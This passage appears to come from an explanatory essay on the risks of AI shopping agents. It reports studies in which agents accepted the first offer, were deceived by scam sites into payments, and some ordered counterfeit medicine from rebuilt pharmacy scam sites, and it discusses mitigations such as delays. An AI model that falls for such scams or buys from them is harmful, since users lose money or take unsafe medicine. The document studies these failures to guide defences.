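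But Sonnet 4.5 shared a different weakness with every other model in the study. The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the value customers got fell by 4% with GPT-4o and 65% with Sonnet 4.

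These are older models in a simulated market, but they illustrate a loss that payment disputes can't repair. If an agent pays $180 for a vacuum cleaner that another shop sells for $150, the user gets one that works and may never learn of the lower price. If a seller gets a million agents to overpay by $10 each, it collects an extra $10 million, and no single buyer has much reason to complain.

Unlike a payment, which a bank can refund, a secret can't be taken back once a stranger has learned it. The agents in Wu and colleagues' test were deceived by 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. When the user's own request supplied a password or recovery code, no agent submitted it.

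An ordinary purchase still gives information away. To order the vacuum cleaner, the agent has to tell the fake shop the user's name and home address. A payment company can replace the card number with a token, but a courier needs a real address. Sending parcels to a collection point would reduce the harm but be less convenient. Institutions protect more sensitive information mainly by limiting which staff can see it. An agent's developer can similarly limit what the agent sees, but can only withhold information that the task doesn't need.

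When harm is irreversible, the size of the payment may be a poor measure of the damage. The rebuilt scam sites included pharmacies that sold unlicensed or counterfeit medicine. DeepSeek's model ordered from them in 60% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Luna never did, though there were only about ten such sites. A refund returns the buyer's money but doesn't undo any harm from taking the medicine.

Institutions usually handle irreversible decisions by slowing them down, with a second signature or a waiting period. An agent could similarly reserve a hotel room instead of prepaying, choose a ticket that the user can cancel, or hold an unusual order until the next day. Each of these leaves more time for a person or a second source to show that a claim was false. However, refundable tickets are often more expensive, and a good offer may expire overnight. When an agent orders medicine, a delay only helps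 if somebody uses it to check the pharmacy.
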